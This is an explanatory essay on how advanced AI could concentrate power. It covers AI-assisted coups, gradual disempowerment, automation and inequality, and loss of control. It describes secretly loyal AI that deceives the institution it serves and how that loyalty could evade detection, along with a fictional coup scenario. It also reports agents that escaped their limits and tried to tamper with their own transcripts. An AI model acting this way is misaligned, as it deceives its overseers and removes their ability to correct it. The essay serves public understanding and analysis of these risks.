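A secretly loyal AI system appears to serve an institution but actually serves someone else. Like a human spy, it would choose how to help its master as circumstances changed, whereas a simple backdoor triggers a particular behaviour in response to a rare input. Researchers have trained AI systems to hide their aims, but Forethought described this deception in 2025 as basic and easy to discover. The training also took a great deal of technical work, which would be difficult to do unnoticed on a prominent model.

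Both obstacles could shrink once AI systems do most AI research. A chief executive with obedient AI researchers would not need human accomplices, and fewer employees would be watching. Each secretly loyal generation of AI could help build the next, until one controlled military equipment. An army that tested its purchases carefully might still miss the hidden loyalty, because someone could have introduced it years earlier inside the company. If that company's AI was far better than anyone else's, nobody outside would be equipped to check.

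Davidson gave Filan several reasons this might not work. A company could not predict what tests outsiders would later invent, so someone might expose the plot five years later by examining an old copy of the model. Real military equipment would also consist of hundreds of specialised systems interacting in complicated ways, and contractors would review their designs. It might be impossible to make all the systems secretly loyal to one person. The plotter would also have to be sure that a system built to deceive everyone else was not deceiving him too, and that it would hand over the power it seized.

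### Capabilities that few people can use

Exclusive access means that a few people can use AI that is far better than anyone else's at, for example, political strategy, weapons research or hacking. It could arise if one project pulls ahead of the others, or if a few people inside a project shut everyone else out.

Forethought expects the number of leading projects to fall. When its report appeared, the cost of developing a frontier model was growing about 2.5-fold each year. A US congressional commission had also called for a Manhattan Project for AI, which could put the country's best researchers and chips under one authority. An intelligence explosion might let the first project to automate its research leave the others behind. Before any such explosion, however, followers could often match an older frontier model within a year or two, because the computing power needed for a given level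 of performance was falling threefold each year. The number of groups training models near the frontier had also risen, from four between 2000 and 2020 to more than twenty afterwards.

Power could become concentrated inside one company even if several companies had similarly capable AI. Many employees now have access to their company's best models because they need them to build the next ones. Once AI could do that work, the company would have less reason to give people access and might restrict it for security. Its chief executive could demand an exemption, as could a head of state who claimed that national security required it. The chief executive could also decide how many of the company's chips to use for his own projects.

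Each risk factor makes the others more likely. An executive whose AI researchers were loyal only to him could order them to build secret loyalties into future models. A president with exclusive access to a brilliant AI strategist could ask it how to persuade the army to accept robots that obeyed him. Even if millions of people used a secretly loyal system, it could give its master exclusive access to its best work and give everyone else slightly worse advice.

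Forethought combines all three in a scenario called Project Prometheus. In 2030, the US government puts frontier AI development under a single authority and appoints a fictional scientist, Nathan Reeves, to run it. He replaces his researchers with AI systems that answer only to him. He begins to fear that the Pentagon will misuse the technology, and an AI adviser that only he can use suggests making all future systems secretly loyal to him. No outside body has AI good enough to detect this. The armed forces then adopt drones, tanks and communications networks that have this hidden loyalty. When the president tries to escalate a foreign conflict, Reeves has robots surround the White House and declares himself head of state.

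Reeves eventually needs no human supporters, but the government first has to give him the opportunity by centralising AI development, leaving him without effective supervision, letting him replace his staff, relying on his project for its weapons, and deploying weapons that can overpower everyone else. If each step independently had a 50% chance of happening, all five would happen about 3% of the time. But the steps aren't independent, because a government terrified of a foreign rival would be more likely to take each of them.

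### Robot armies, ordinary coups and elected leaders

Reeves uses automated forces, which would be a new way to seize a state. Forethought describes three ways to gain such forces besides secret loyalty. The command structure could give one leader too much authority over the machines, a group with much better hacking abilities could take control of them, or someone could quickly build a private force in secret. Doing so is nearly impossible now because so many workers would have to know about it. Automated factories might remove that obstacle, though they would still need land, materials and electricity, all of which leave traces.

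AI could also assist a conventional coup in which people still do the fighting. Singh's theory suggests that if most officers relied on the same AI adviser, whoever controlled it could help the coup by telling them all at once that their colleagues had already joined. The officers might then join because they believed the claim, which would make it true. This deception would be harder if officers used several independent advisers or telephoned one another.

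An elected leader can reach a similar position gradually, by filling the courts and the legislature with loyalists and removing one check after another. Venezuela was a healthy democracy for decades in the twentieth century, but by 2020 most observers considered it authoritarian. The process can be reversed before it is complete. In 2023, Polish voters removed a governing party that had spent eight years weakening the courts.

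AI could help such a leader even if the army kept its human soldiers. Governments often have legal powers they rarely use because they lack staff. With cheap AI workers, a president could have every opponent's taxes and permits examined for violations while leaving supporters alone. Replacing officials with AI would also remove people who might refuse an order or report it to a journalist. This would matter most in bodies that are supposed to restrain the president, such as electoral commissions.

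It is less clear whether AI could outmanoeuvre experienced politicians. Davidson was surprised by studies in which AI was about as persuasive as the most persuasive people. In one, University of Zurich researchers had AI systems pose as people on Reddit. But he expected AI to take longer to master planning a political campaign than coding or mathematics, because a computer can check answers in those fields immediately, while the effects of a political decision appear slowly and are hard to separate from those of other causes.

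Davidson suggests that an AI company and a head of state would have different advantages in seizing power. The company would have its best AI before anyone else, but it would have to hide its intentions from employees, customers and the army. A head of state would have to force his way into AI development, but he could openly demand loyal systems and call the demand legitimate. Arms manufacturers do not seem to have staged coups with their own weapons, which Davidson attributes to soldiers having to operate the weapons and several companies supplying them. A single company supplying autonomous weapons would face neither obstacle. He worries most about countries such as China and Russia, where the leader has already removed most checks on his power and would only have to remove the rest through automation.

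### Who could stop it?

Filan asked why other people could not use their own AI to stop the plotter. They might succeed against a company, because its competitors could examine its models, and if half the armed forces used another supplier's systems, the company could not expect to win. Comparable AI would be less useful against a president who had already made the army's robots loyal to him. The state would own the robots and choose their software, so the opposition could have excellent AI advice on strategy and still have no control over them.

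Armed forces have strong reasons to be careful about automation, since they already worry about foreign spies in their supply chains. Forethought thinks that competition with other countries could override this caution, particularly in a war. The army would not have to automate everything for a coup to succeed. Davidson argues that it could be enough if 10% of the machines obeyed the plotter and the other 90% did nothing during a constitutional crisis. A rule that machines stay neutral when the law is unclear would therefore help whoever moved first. If many human troops remained, the coup would also require them to believe that resistance was hopeless.

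A court can rule a takeover illegal, but it depends on other people to enforce the ruling. While soldiers are human, the ruling still matters because it affects what each soldier expects the others to do. Public resistance works partly in the same way. During the 2016 coup attempt in Turkey, the plotters captured a major television station, but President Erdoğan addressed the country through an aide's phone, crowds surrounded the tanks, and every major opposition party condemned the coup. Orbach takes this case as evidence against Singh's view that demonstrations are unlikely to stop a coup. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that gave up power because so much of society was dissatisfied with it.

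Robots would confront a crowd when ordered to, and strikes would lose most of their force if machines ran the economy. But a ruler could not ignore the public until machines had largely replaced both soldiers and workers. A state with robot soldiers could clear protesters from a square, but it still couldn't keep the country running if its human doctors, engineers and lorry drivers went on strike.

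Established democracies almost never experience successful military coups, which is the best evidence against this scenario. Singh's article *The Myth of the Coup Contagion* (2022) counts six successful and three failed coups in twelve months, mainly in African countries that were already prone to them. In the Democracy Paradox interview, he says that the most vulnerable governments are those between firm democracy and firm dictatorship. Poverty also raises the risk, and so do past coups, because they affect whether officers expect the next one to succeed. He does not claim to know why firm democracies are safe, but their governments may be more legitimate or better at discovering plots.

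Whether this record would hold with automated forces depends on the reason for it. If democracies are safe because soldiers respect the constitution and expect their colleagues to do the same, that protection would disappear with the soldiers unless designers built something equivalent into the machines. Democracies might remain safe if the reason is that they catch plots early, and AI could help them do it. The record is much less reassuring about elected leaders who dismantle checks from within, as Venezuela shows. Foreign punishment might also be weaker. Since the Cold War, donors have often cut off aid after a coup, and the average number of successful coups has fallen from about five a year to 3.7. But the country with the world's best AI would not depend on aid.

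Forethought's report does not estimate how many leaders would try to seize power or how likely an AI-enabled coup is. Some critics accept the threat but worry that politicians would react badly to warnings about it. A president who feared a coup by an AI company might put his own allies in charge of the company, or speed up a race with China to make sure his side won. Either response would concentrate power further. Others object that even if only a few trustworthy people controlled the AI, a hacker could impersonate one of them and give the same orders.

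### How far automation has gone

The routes that depend on robot armies require machines that no army is publicly known to have. Forethought judged in April 2025 that military systems were not autonomous or widespread enough for a group to stage a coup by hacking them. Drones have transformed the war in Ukraine, but people still operate most of them, and soldiers still hold the ground. In December 2024, a Ukrainian brigade attacked Russian positions near Kharkiv using only aerial drones and ground robots, which people controlled remotely. The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not ban weapons that select and attack targets on their own.

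Governments have adopted AI faster in offices than on the battlefield. In 2025, the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, and both Anthropic and OpenAI offered their assistants to US federal agencies for a dollar. Using several suppliers reduces the risk that one person could secretly control all of the government's AI. Most of these assistants help officials write, search and summarise, and officials can still refuse to sign what an assistant drafts. The civil service is still far from automated, but a leader who wanted fewer officials could dismiss them more easily once software could do part of their work.

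In spring 2026, Anthropic withheld its Claude Mythos model from general release because it considered the model too dangerous. Britain's AI Security Institute found that Mythos could discover and exploit software vulnerabilities on its own and carry out multi-stage attacks. Some people concluded that a coup had become easier, because a smaller, less expert group could now disrupt important infrastructure during a political crisis. On this view, plotters would not need robot soldiers if the disruption kept loyal forces from responding in time.

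But disrupting a state is much easier than ruling it. A plotter has to convince the army that he has won, and a communications breakdown could stop him from doing so as easily as it stops the government from replying. Hacking also does not supply the people or machines needed to occupy ministries and give orders that others will follow. Mythos is therefore evidence that AI is acquiring one of the abilities in Forethought's scenarios, but much weaker evidence that a small group could now take over a country.

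Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave companies including Apple, Amazon Web Services, Google and JPMorgan Chase access to the Mythos model so that they could repair weaknesses before attackers had similar tools. This probably made a successful attack less likely, but it also let one private company decide which institutions could protect themselves first, under criteria that no legislature had approved. A government that needed a company's permission to secure its own networks would have a strong reason to take control of the company. Exclusive access to the model could then pass from a chief executive to a head of state who already commanded an army.

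## Could most people lose political power without a coup?

Ordinary people could lose political power without anyone seizing it, because much of that power depends on governments needing their labour, taxes and military service. If machines did the work and the fighting, a country might keep holding elections, but its rulers would have less and less reason to care what voters wanted. Several writers have concluded that democracy could decay this way over years or decades. How likely this is depends a good deal on why democracy spread.

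### Why elites gave people the vote

*Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000) argues that the rich let the poor majority vote, even though it could then tax them, for fear of a revolution that would have taken far more from them. Britain extended the vote in 1832, 1867 and 1884, and taxes rose from about 8% of national product in 1867 to about 19% in 1927.

The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2024) published a simple version of the theory when it awarded Acemoglu, Robinson and Simon Johnson the Nobel prize in economics. A small elite rules over the masses. Everyone can earn *A* in the formal economy or a smaller amount, *B*, in the informal one. The elite would take everything the masses earned formally, so they work informally, where the elite can find and take only a fraction θ of their income. A revolution always succeeds in this version, but it destroys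 part of the economy and leaves everyone with μA, where μ is the fraction that survives. The masses therefore revolt if

μA > (1 − θ)B

Suppose *A* is 100, *B* is 60, θ is one half, and 90% of people belong to the masses. Under elite rule, each of the masses keeps 30 and each member of the elite gets 370. If more than 30% of the economy would survive a revolution, the masses will revolt unless they get the vote. The elite prefers to grant it first, because each of its members then gets 100 rather than whatever is left after the fighting. If less than 30% would survive, the threat of revolution isn't credible, and each member of the elite keeps 370.

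Acemoglu and Robinson's later models also let the elite repress a revolt. If repression were certain to work but cost the elite 80% of its income, each member would be left with 74 and would rather concede. If it cost 10%, each would be left with 333 and would choose repression.

An elite that fears revolt could offer the poor money instead of votes, but it could stop paying once the threat had passed. Extending the vote is a more credible promise because it lets the majority set future taxes. Acemoglu and Robinson find that money may be enough where the poor are organised well enough to threaten revolt at almost any time, since the elite then has to keep paying. They suggest that this may be why Germany, which had the most developed socialist party of the nineteenth century, introduced a welfare state in the 1880s without extending the vote.

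Some of the history fits the theory well. Democratic Audit's *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation* cites 1848, when revolutions broke out in France and parts of Germany and democratic reforms followed in Denmark, Luxembourg, Belgium and the Netherlands. But the timing alone doesn't show that fear of revolution caused these reforms. Elites may have come to believe that wider voting was right, one faction may have wanted new supporters against a rival, or the middle class may have pushed for reform. Acemoglu and Robinson accept that all three contributed, especially to votes for women, but think that fear mattered most in giving the vote to poorer people in Britain, France, Germany and Sweden.

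If elites shared power mainly because they were afraid, machines that removed the danger could also remove their reason for sharing power. If they shared it because their values had changed, it is much less obvious why automation would change those values back.

### What automation would change

Garfinkel (2021), in *Is democracy a fad?*, applied the theory to a world where machines do nearly all the work. He first used it to explain why democracy spread alongside industry. Voters could easily divide a large estate among themselves, so landowners had a lot to fear from them. A factory was harder to divide, and its owner could threaten to build the next one elsewhere. Industrialists also benefited from some things voters wanted, such as schools. Refusing reform also became more dangerous, because workers lived close together in cities and armies depended on mass conscription.

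Automation would reverse most of this. The elite could easily repress people once machines had replaced soldiers and police, and strikes would no longer hurt it. It would also lose more by conceding, because people without work would live on investments or welfare, and a large class with no investments would have strong reason to vote for radical redistribution. Schools and hospitals would no longer benefit the elite by making workers more productive.

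In the example above, however, 270 of the elite's 370 comes from other people's work. If that work became worthless, the elite would have nothing to take and much less to gain by ruling harshly. It might also be rich enough to keep everyone comfortable at trivial cost. But voters would also want control over the army and over which machines get built, and even a generous elite could refuse to give it to them.

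Garfinkel also pointed out that nearly all states were dictatorships for about five thousand years, and that democracy has been common for only about two hundred. Other trends have lasted that long and then reversed, including democracy in ancient Greece and witch-hunting in early modern Europe. He put the chance at about four in five that, if people and states still exist in a thousand years, a substantially smaller share of people will live in proper democracies than today. One reader called this premature because Garfinkel had not counted how many centuries-old trends reverse and how many last, as Christianity and Islam have. Garfinkel warned against trusting any theory of democratisation too much, and thought that this one neglected culture.

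### How influence could drain away

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) extend the argument from the state to the economy and culture. They think people keep all three roughly in line with their wishes in two ways. People steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or boycotting a company. People also have influence because all three need human labour and thought to function. This second influence is easy to overlook because it has always been there.

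In the economy, a company that replaces staff with cheaper AI can undercut its competitors, which then have to do the same. Next it lets AI choose suppliers and investments, because waiting for human approval is too slow. Employers also have to pay payroll taxes and minimum wages for people but not for software. Young people stop training for jobs they expect to disappear, which leaves employers with fewer people to hire. Consumer spending is now about 70% of American GDP, but as wages shrink, people buy less, and companies have less reason to make things for them. Dividends or state payments might still make people richer than they are today, even as their share of the economy shrank. In the worst case, AI-run businesses would outbid them for land and energy.

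Kulveit and colleagues apply evolutionary theory to culture. Ideas and customs compete to spread, and some do so by exploiting people, as an addictive game does. Until now, all of them have needed people to spread, so an ideology that destroyed its followers tended to die with them. Ideas that AI systems produce and pass to one another might not have that limit. People would also willingly let AI into their culture, because it can offer endless patience, cheap entertainment and personal advice.

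The paper's early example is "Sydney", the moody and sometimes hostile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts became training data, and a few lines of prompting could later make other companies' models behave like Sydney. This did little harm, and it still depended on people who found Sydney entertaining enough to share. The example shows that machines can help a cultural pattern survive, but not that a culture can continue without people.

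The state would stop depending on people in several areas at once. AI companies would pay the taxes. Automated surveillance and policing could stop a protest before it grew. Politicians would ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing ones meant. Citizens would still vote, but they and the people they elected might not understand enough to change much.

These three systems can check one another, as when governments regulate companies or public opinion restrains governments, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that their influence on one another can just as easily be harmful. The tobacco industry, for example, spent decades using its profits to shape laws and public attitudes. AI companies could likewise use their profits to win favourable laws and public acceptance, which would bring them more profits.

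Attempts to repair one system can also put more strain on another. If the government taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, people would depend on the government instead of employers, while the government would no longer need them. If it regulated AI-made media to protect the public, it would gain more say over what the public heard. All of this could happen without anyone wanting it, and Kulveit and colleagues admit that they know of no concrete, plausible plan for stopping it.

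Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that this story leaves out conflict. All its feedback loops make matters worse, and the people losing their jobs and influence hardly fight back. In real societies, they form movements, elect different governments and sometimes reject a technology altogether. Jedlička cites the historian Alex Roland, who describes technology as opening a door that people must still decide to walk through. He also argues that people act on what they expect. For example, a rumour that a sound bank will fail can make customers withdraw their money, which causes the bank to fail. The expectation of superhuman AI could therefore cause a political upheaval, which he calls a social singularity, before the technology arrived.

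Kulveit and colleagues consider resistance, but think that those who resist will lose to competitors who don't. For instance, a country that protected human jobs could fall behind its rivals. Neither side has measured whether resistance or competition is stronger. Resistance is most plausible early on, but it might not help, because a government alarmed by riots over unemployment could automate its police sooner.

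### The example of oil-rich states

Some governments, which political scientists call rentier states, get much of their income from a resource such as oil rather than from most of their citizens' work. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) argues that advanced AI would put every government in this position. In their view, powerful institutions look after people because people bring in taxes or profits, and because they can threaten those in charge by voting or revolting. AI that replaced workers would remove the first reason, and automated security forces would weaken the second. Governments and companies would then invest in data centres and robots rather than in schools.

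The name comes from the "resource curse", the tendency of resource-rich countries to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with more varied economies. The pattern has large exceptions. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each earned a little over $8,000 per person from natural resources in the two decades to 2014, and the same autocrat had ruled each country since the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell from 263 to 109 per thousand, and most people remained extremely poor.

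The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog attribute this kind of difference to rulers' fear of revolt. Those who faced a credible threat, as several Gulf monarchs did, built generous welfare states. This is close to Acemoglu and Robinson's account of Germany. Drago and Laine are not very reassured by it, because a ruler with automated surveillance and cheap armed drones might not need welfare spending to prevent a revolt.

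Norway is a more hopeful case. It has put its oil income into a public fund worth over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 for each citizen, and it remains one of the world's healthiest democracies. When it found oil, it already had a stable democracy, a competent civil service and an active press, which may have protected its democracy. A 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already quite democratic did not.

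The cause of the curse remains in dispute. In the LessWrong discussion of *The Intelligence Curse*, a commenter complained that Norway and Congo differ in too many ways to show that good institutions explain their different outcomes. A badly governed country may also depend on oil because no other industry has had a chance to develop, so oil could look like the cause of problems that came first. Comparing countries before and after they discover oil helps address this problem, because the timing of a discovery depends partly on geology and luck. Resources can also do damage in a different way from the one Drago and Laine describe. According to Econbrowser's *Is a Natural Resource Curse Crowding Out US Renewable Energy?*, gold and sugar encouraged oligarchy in Spain's American colonies from the start, whereas England's northern colonies had little gold and had to encourage private enterprise.

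Norway shows that an established democracy can survive a great deal of oil revenue. Even if strong institutions are the reason, they have not been tested against the loss of human labour. Only about 30% of the Norwegian government's revenue comes from oil, so it still needs its citizens to work and pay taxes, and it also needs them to staff its army. A government that got nearly all its revenue from AI companies would resemble Saudi Arabia's, which gets about 75% of its revenue from oil. At present, corporate taxes of every kind supply only about 12% of government revenue in the average developed country.

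AI also differs from oil in ways that could make the curse weaker or stronger. Competition might force AI companies to cut their prices, which would pass much of the gain to customers and leave less for owners to collect or governments to tax. But oil eventually runs out or loses its value, which gives a far-sighted ruler a reason to educate his people. Saudi Arabia is trying to build other industries for this reason. AI would keep improving, so a ruler who relied on it might have less reason to educate people.

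### Oligarchy behind elections

Rose Hadshar, who co-wrote Forethought's report on coups, described in an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours how an oligarchy might rule without abolishing elections. In her scenario, Americans still vote. Small groups within the parties choose the candidates, but they increasingly leave the choice to technology companies' AI systems, which favour candidates friendly to those companies. Nobody has a job, so candidates compete by promising bigger state payments. Voters are getting richer and accept this arrangement. A few oligarchs decide foreign policy and where the country invests, and shape what the public believes.

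A company could gain this sort of influence without outgrowing its state. Money already buys some political power, but Hadshar thinks AI would make the exchange much more efficient. A billionaire who wants thousands of people to work for him today has to find, persuade and organise them, and large organisations become unwieldy. In future he could buy more computing power and run more copies of an AI. The rich could afford the most copies, and people with nothing to sell but their labour would lose their bargaining power.

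Hadshar worries mainly that the public would fail to stop an oligarchy, which hardly anyone wants to live under, because people would not understand what was happening. Events might move too fast, or those gaining power might deliberately confuse everyone else. The oligarchs would not need to break any visible rule, unlike an elected leader who dismantles courts and packs commissions.

Acemoglu and Robinson define a captured democracy as one whose economic institutions serve a small elite. They distinguish the power that law gives people from the power they have in practice through money, organisation or force. A group that loses legal power has a reason to invest more in practical power. After the American Civil War, former slaves in the South gained the vote, but the region largely kept its plantations and cheap labour. White elites restricted workers' movement, used violence and intimidation,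 and took the vote away from most Black citizens. This is a precedent for oligarchy alongside elections, but the effort these elites put into controlling who voted suggests that elections were a danger to them.

The same danger would exist in Hadshar's scenario. As long as the army obeyed whoever won elections, a single outsider who won by promising to break up or nationalise the AI companies could undo the arrangement. To prevent this, the oligarchs would have to control who could stand and what voters heard, and rival companies would have reasons to expose one another. Hadshar does not think today's AI could bring her scenario about. If AI stopped improving now, she would expect companies to have about as much influence as powerful companies have had before.

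### Who would own the machines?

People who could not sell their labour might still live well, and keep some influence, if they owned part of the machinery. *Capital in the 22nd Century* (Trammell and Patel, 2025) began a dispute over whether they would. In 2013, the economist Thomas Piketty argued that inequality tends to grow without limit unless wars or redistribution interrupt it, because the rich save more and earn better returns. Philip Trammell, an economist at Stanford, and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel think he was wrong about the past but is probably right about the future. Until now, capital has needed labour. A hammer is worth little without someone to use it, so as the rich accumulated hammers, workers became more valuable and their wages rose. Machines that work without people would break this link between accumulating capital and rising wages.

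Economists describe the link with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily firms can replace workers with machines. In a standard model of production,

capital's income / labour's income = c × (K/L)^((σ−1)/σ)

where *K* is the amount of capital, *L* is the amount of labour and *c* is a constant. Suppose that labour now gets 60% of all income and the amount of capital per worker grows tenfold. If σ is 0.5, labour's share rises to about 94%, because workers have become the scarce ingredient. If σ is 2, it falls to about 32%, and it keeps falling as capital accumulates.

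The economist Brian Albrecht points out in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* that most estimates of σ are well below 1. This is good evidence against Piketty's account of the past, but weaker evidence about full automation, because the estimates come from economies in which nearly every machine needed someone to run it. Trammell and Patel claim that AI would push σ above 1.

If that happens, they expect the descendants of today's most patient and sophisticated AI investors to own nearly everything. In Forethought's *Will automation cause runaway inequality?*, Trammell adds that private investments, which most savers cannot buy, are already concentrating wealth, and that inheritance would matter much more once nobody could earn a fortune by working. The essay discusses a worldwide tax on capital as the remedy, since owners could move their wealth out of any one country that taxed it.

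Critics have attacked the argument's assumptions. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, complains in *Dos Capital* that economic debates about AI often depend on unstated assumptions, some of them absurd. According to Slashdot's *Stratechery Pushes Back on AI Capital Dystopia Predictions*, Ben Thompson of the newsletter Stratechery doubts one such assumption, that AI could take over everything while property law stayed the same. A share certificate is worth something only if courts, police and company managers respect it. If they no longer had to, the patient investor's descendants might own the galaxies on paper without controlling them.

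The decline of the European aristocracy is a historical parallel. When the Industrial Revolution began, landowners had most of the capital and dominated politics, yet within one or two centuries they had become marginal, peacefully in many countries. Their capital was in land, but the fastest growth came from factories, mines and railways. Many of the new firms started small and grew on their own profits, so landowners could not simply buy a share in all of them. A gradual loss of economic share was enough to ruin their position. A class that keeps half of its share of the economy in each generation has about 3% of its original share left after five.

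Ordinary people with savings could end up like the aristocrats. If growth came from new companies, a pension fund invested in today's large ones would miss most of it. Even if the fund owned shares in the new companies, their managers would know far more about the business than millions of scattered shareholders and would make most of the decisions. Savers might be much richer than their parents but have less say in how the economy developed.

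The parallel also counts against Trammell and Patel's argument, since it suggests that today's AI investors could lose their lead to people who are not yet rich. It is less reassuring for everyone else. Workers gained bargaining power because the industrialists who replaced the landowners needed their labor, but the owners of fully automated companies would not need it.

### What voters could do first

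Americans still earn most of their country's income by working, which is strong evidence that full automation has not arrived. Kulveit and colleagues put labour's share of American GDP at about 60% and describe it as remarkably stable for over a century. Other measures show a fall of several percentage points since about 2000, but that fall began long before modern AI, and economists also blame globalisation and the growing power of large companies.

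Labour's share of income is weaker evidence that any loss of influence would come slowly. In one model of automation, based on work by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, wages rise at first because people become more productive at the tasks that machines can't do. Wages collapse before automation is complete, but only when few such tasks remain. Labour's share also doesn't measure who makes decisions. Kulveit and colleagues therefore want governments to track AI's own share of GDP and the proportion of major corporate decisions that AI systems make.

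While people still have leverage, they could use it to tax AI companies, spread ownership or create a public fund like Norway's. Acemoglu and Robinson's model supports acting early, because an elite can break a promise it made under pressure once the pressure has gone. The model also suggests that the form of these measures matters, because a monthly payment that a government can cancel is much less secure than shares that people own or a constitutional right that courts enforce. Even shares and rights depend on someone being willing to enforce them. Heavy taxes might also drive AI companies abroad.

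Institutions can also outlast the conditions that created them. Pensioners neither work nor serve in the army, yet governments are afraid to cut their pensions because they vote. The Royal Swedish Academy notes that all 27 countries counted as democracies in 1920 were democracies in 2020. The comparison leaves out interruptions such as Germany's twelve years under the Nazis, but it suggests that democracy tends to come back. The Academy argues that democracy lasts because people build parties, unions and other organisations around it and then fight to keep them, and because voters gain more control over the army. Automation would leave many of these organisations in place, though a union would have little power without workers. Pensioners are also less secure than they look, since they live in countries where other people still work and could strike.

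Some work may survive because people want other people to do it. Thompson notes that when machines took over most farm labour, people found other valuable things to do. Parents may always want a human teacher for their children, and the rich might hire human staff as a status symbol, much as they buy rare paintings. Drago and Laine reply that demand for teachers is not enough, because parents or governments also need the money and the motive to pay for schools. Workers' political power would also depend on which jobs survived, because a government could ignore a strike by butlers but might have to negotiate with striking nurses.

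## Would humans hold power at all, and should an AI govern?

A lead over other countries or an army of robots gives a person power only as long as the machines obey. In *Control Inversion* (2025), Anthony Aguirre argues that they would not obey for long. He directs the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree it can be built safely. Aguirre accepts that tools give power to the people who use them, but expects AI to absorb power instead as it becomes more intelligent, general and autonomous. He writes that the first company or country to build superintelligence "would not control or possess it for long if at all", which would mean that nobody can win a race to rule the world through AI.

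### Why the machines might stop answering to anyone

Aguirre counts an AI system as under meaningful human control only if people can understand it, change its goals, set limits on its behaviour, override its decisions and shut it down in an emergency. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) uses a looser standard, under which a schoolteacher or a political party can be in control without dictating what everyone else does. A ruler could manage without fully understanding his machines, as rulers always have with their armies, but he could hardly do without the power to override the machines or shut them down.

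Even a working off switch may be useless. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that an organisation may have the authority to shut a system down but no acceptable way to run essential services without it. A dictator whose police, tax offices and power grid ran on one AI system would have this problem.

Aguirre distinguishes control from alignment. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, he gave the example of employees who disagree with their chief executive but still do what he says, so they are under his control without being aligned with him. An AI could also be aligned without being under control, if it pursued what was good for people but took no orders from them. Everyone might then live well, but no human could overrule the AI.

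Aguirre first argues that control is adversarial. A system that nobody can switch off can reach almost any goal more easily, so a system with goals of its own has a reason to get around its limits. A superintelligence would be faster and better at strategy than the people enforcing those limits.

Aguirre also appeals to results in computer science. One, presented in *Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained* (2021), is that no test can correctly tell, for every program, whether it would harm people. If such a test existed, it could be applied to a new program that simulates any program P harmlessly, then does something harmful if P finishes. The new program is harmful only if P finishes, so the test would also reveal whether P finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can do this for every program, so the test cannot exist. The proof leaves open whether engineers could show that one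 carefully designed program is safe. Aguirre grants that formally verified systems, made more capable very gradually, might in theory stay under control, but he thinks this would require a near-complete reversal of the industry's priorities.

His second argument applies even to an AI that wants to help. He compares humanity to a chief executive who experiences time at one-fiftieth the speed of his growing company. While he sleeps for eight hours, the company goes through ten 40-hour working weeks. If it makes 20 important decisions in each of its own days, it makes 1,000 in one of his, and at ten minutes each, he can review only 48 of them in an eight-hour day. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, found the comparison persuasive in *Import AI 435* (2025). He notes that well-meaning staff may still work around their boss because waiting for him holds everything up.

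People have kept control of distant subordinates despite slow communication. The East India Company's directors in London could wait a year for a reply from India, and Richard Wellesley, governor-general from 1798, conquered large territories that they had not wanted. The directors and the British government were still able to replace him in 1805, because the officials and officers around him also recognised London's authority. A superintelligence that ran the army itself would not need anyone's agreement to stay in power.

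People would also have more time to intervene in some fields than in others. In Luuk's simulations, a superintelligent agent was only 1.8 times as fast as an ordinary one when the remaining tasks were easy, and 7.5 times as fast when 75% of the possibilities were noise. If each step required a physical experiment, people could inspect the results before the next step began. They would have much less chance to do this in software or finance.

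A controller who is too slow to react to an AI system has to predict what it will do. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control in AI* (2025), which applies methods from safety engineering, warns that such predictions may be poor when the system is complex. Instead of approving every action, people could limit the system's permissions beforehand, have other software monitor it, and rehearse what to do if something goes wrong. A chief executive could likewise forbid his company to borrow money or sign long contracts while he sleeps. Such limits are hard to write because they must still work when circumstances change.

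He could also order everyone to stop until he woke up. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) points out that failing to check AI's work is partly a choice, made because checking takes time that companies in a race do not think they have. Aguirre's third argument is that competition, which already gives companies a reason to delegate work to AI, will keep pushing people to make that choice. AI systems might also copy themselves beyond their owners' reach. Even safeguards that work may not last, because a few years without an accident can make them look unnecessary. This argument depends more on politics than on the nature of intelligence, so it would weaken if governments or companies agreed to slow down.

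The behaviour of current AI systems gives Aguirre some support. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 coordinated over a makeshift message board and, as Chan and colleagues report, tried to tamper with their own transcripts, which could have made their behaviour harder to understand. OpenAI had failed to keep them within their limits. But the incident does not show that superintelligence would be uncontrollable, because these agents were far from superintelligent, investigators could still reconstruct what they had done, and better isolation might have stopped them.

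Someone planning an AI-enabled coup would have particular reason to worry about controlling his AI system, since he must trust it to hand over the state it seizes. He could not rehearse the handover, and the need for secrecy would keep him from asking outside experts to examine the system. If it kept the state for itself, he would have no soldiers or officials to help him take it back. These risks might deter a cautious plotter, but one who wrongly believed his system was loyal would go ahead, and no human would end up in charge.

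### Machines that do as they are told

In *Machines of Faithful Obedience*, Boaz Barak, a computer scientist then at OpenAI, argues that intelligence and obedience are "independent qualities". He expects developers to be able to train AI of any level of intelligence, including superintelligence, to follow the intent behind its instructions and report faithfully on its reasoning and actions. A slow chief executive would be in a much better position with staff like these, because they would know which decisions he would want to make himself and would wait for him even when it was inconvenient.

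Barak says he will not defend this belief in the essay, and he expects approximations that improve over time rather than guarantees. He compares alignment with cryptography, where each binary digit added to a key doubles the number of keys an attacker has to try. Ten extra digits multiply the attacker's work by about a thousand but add very little to the defender's. Nobody knows whether obedience could be made more reliable with so little extra work. If halving the failure rate required twice as much testing, reducing failures a thousandfold would require about a thousand times as much.

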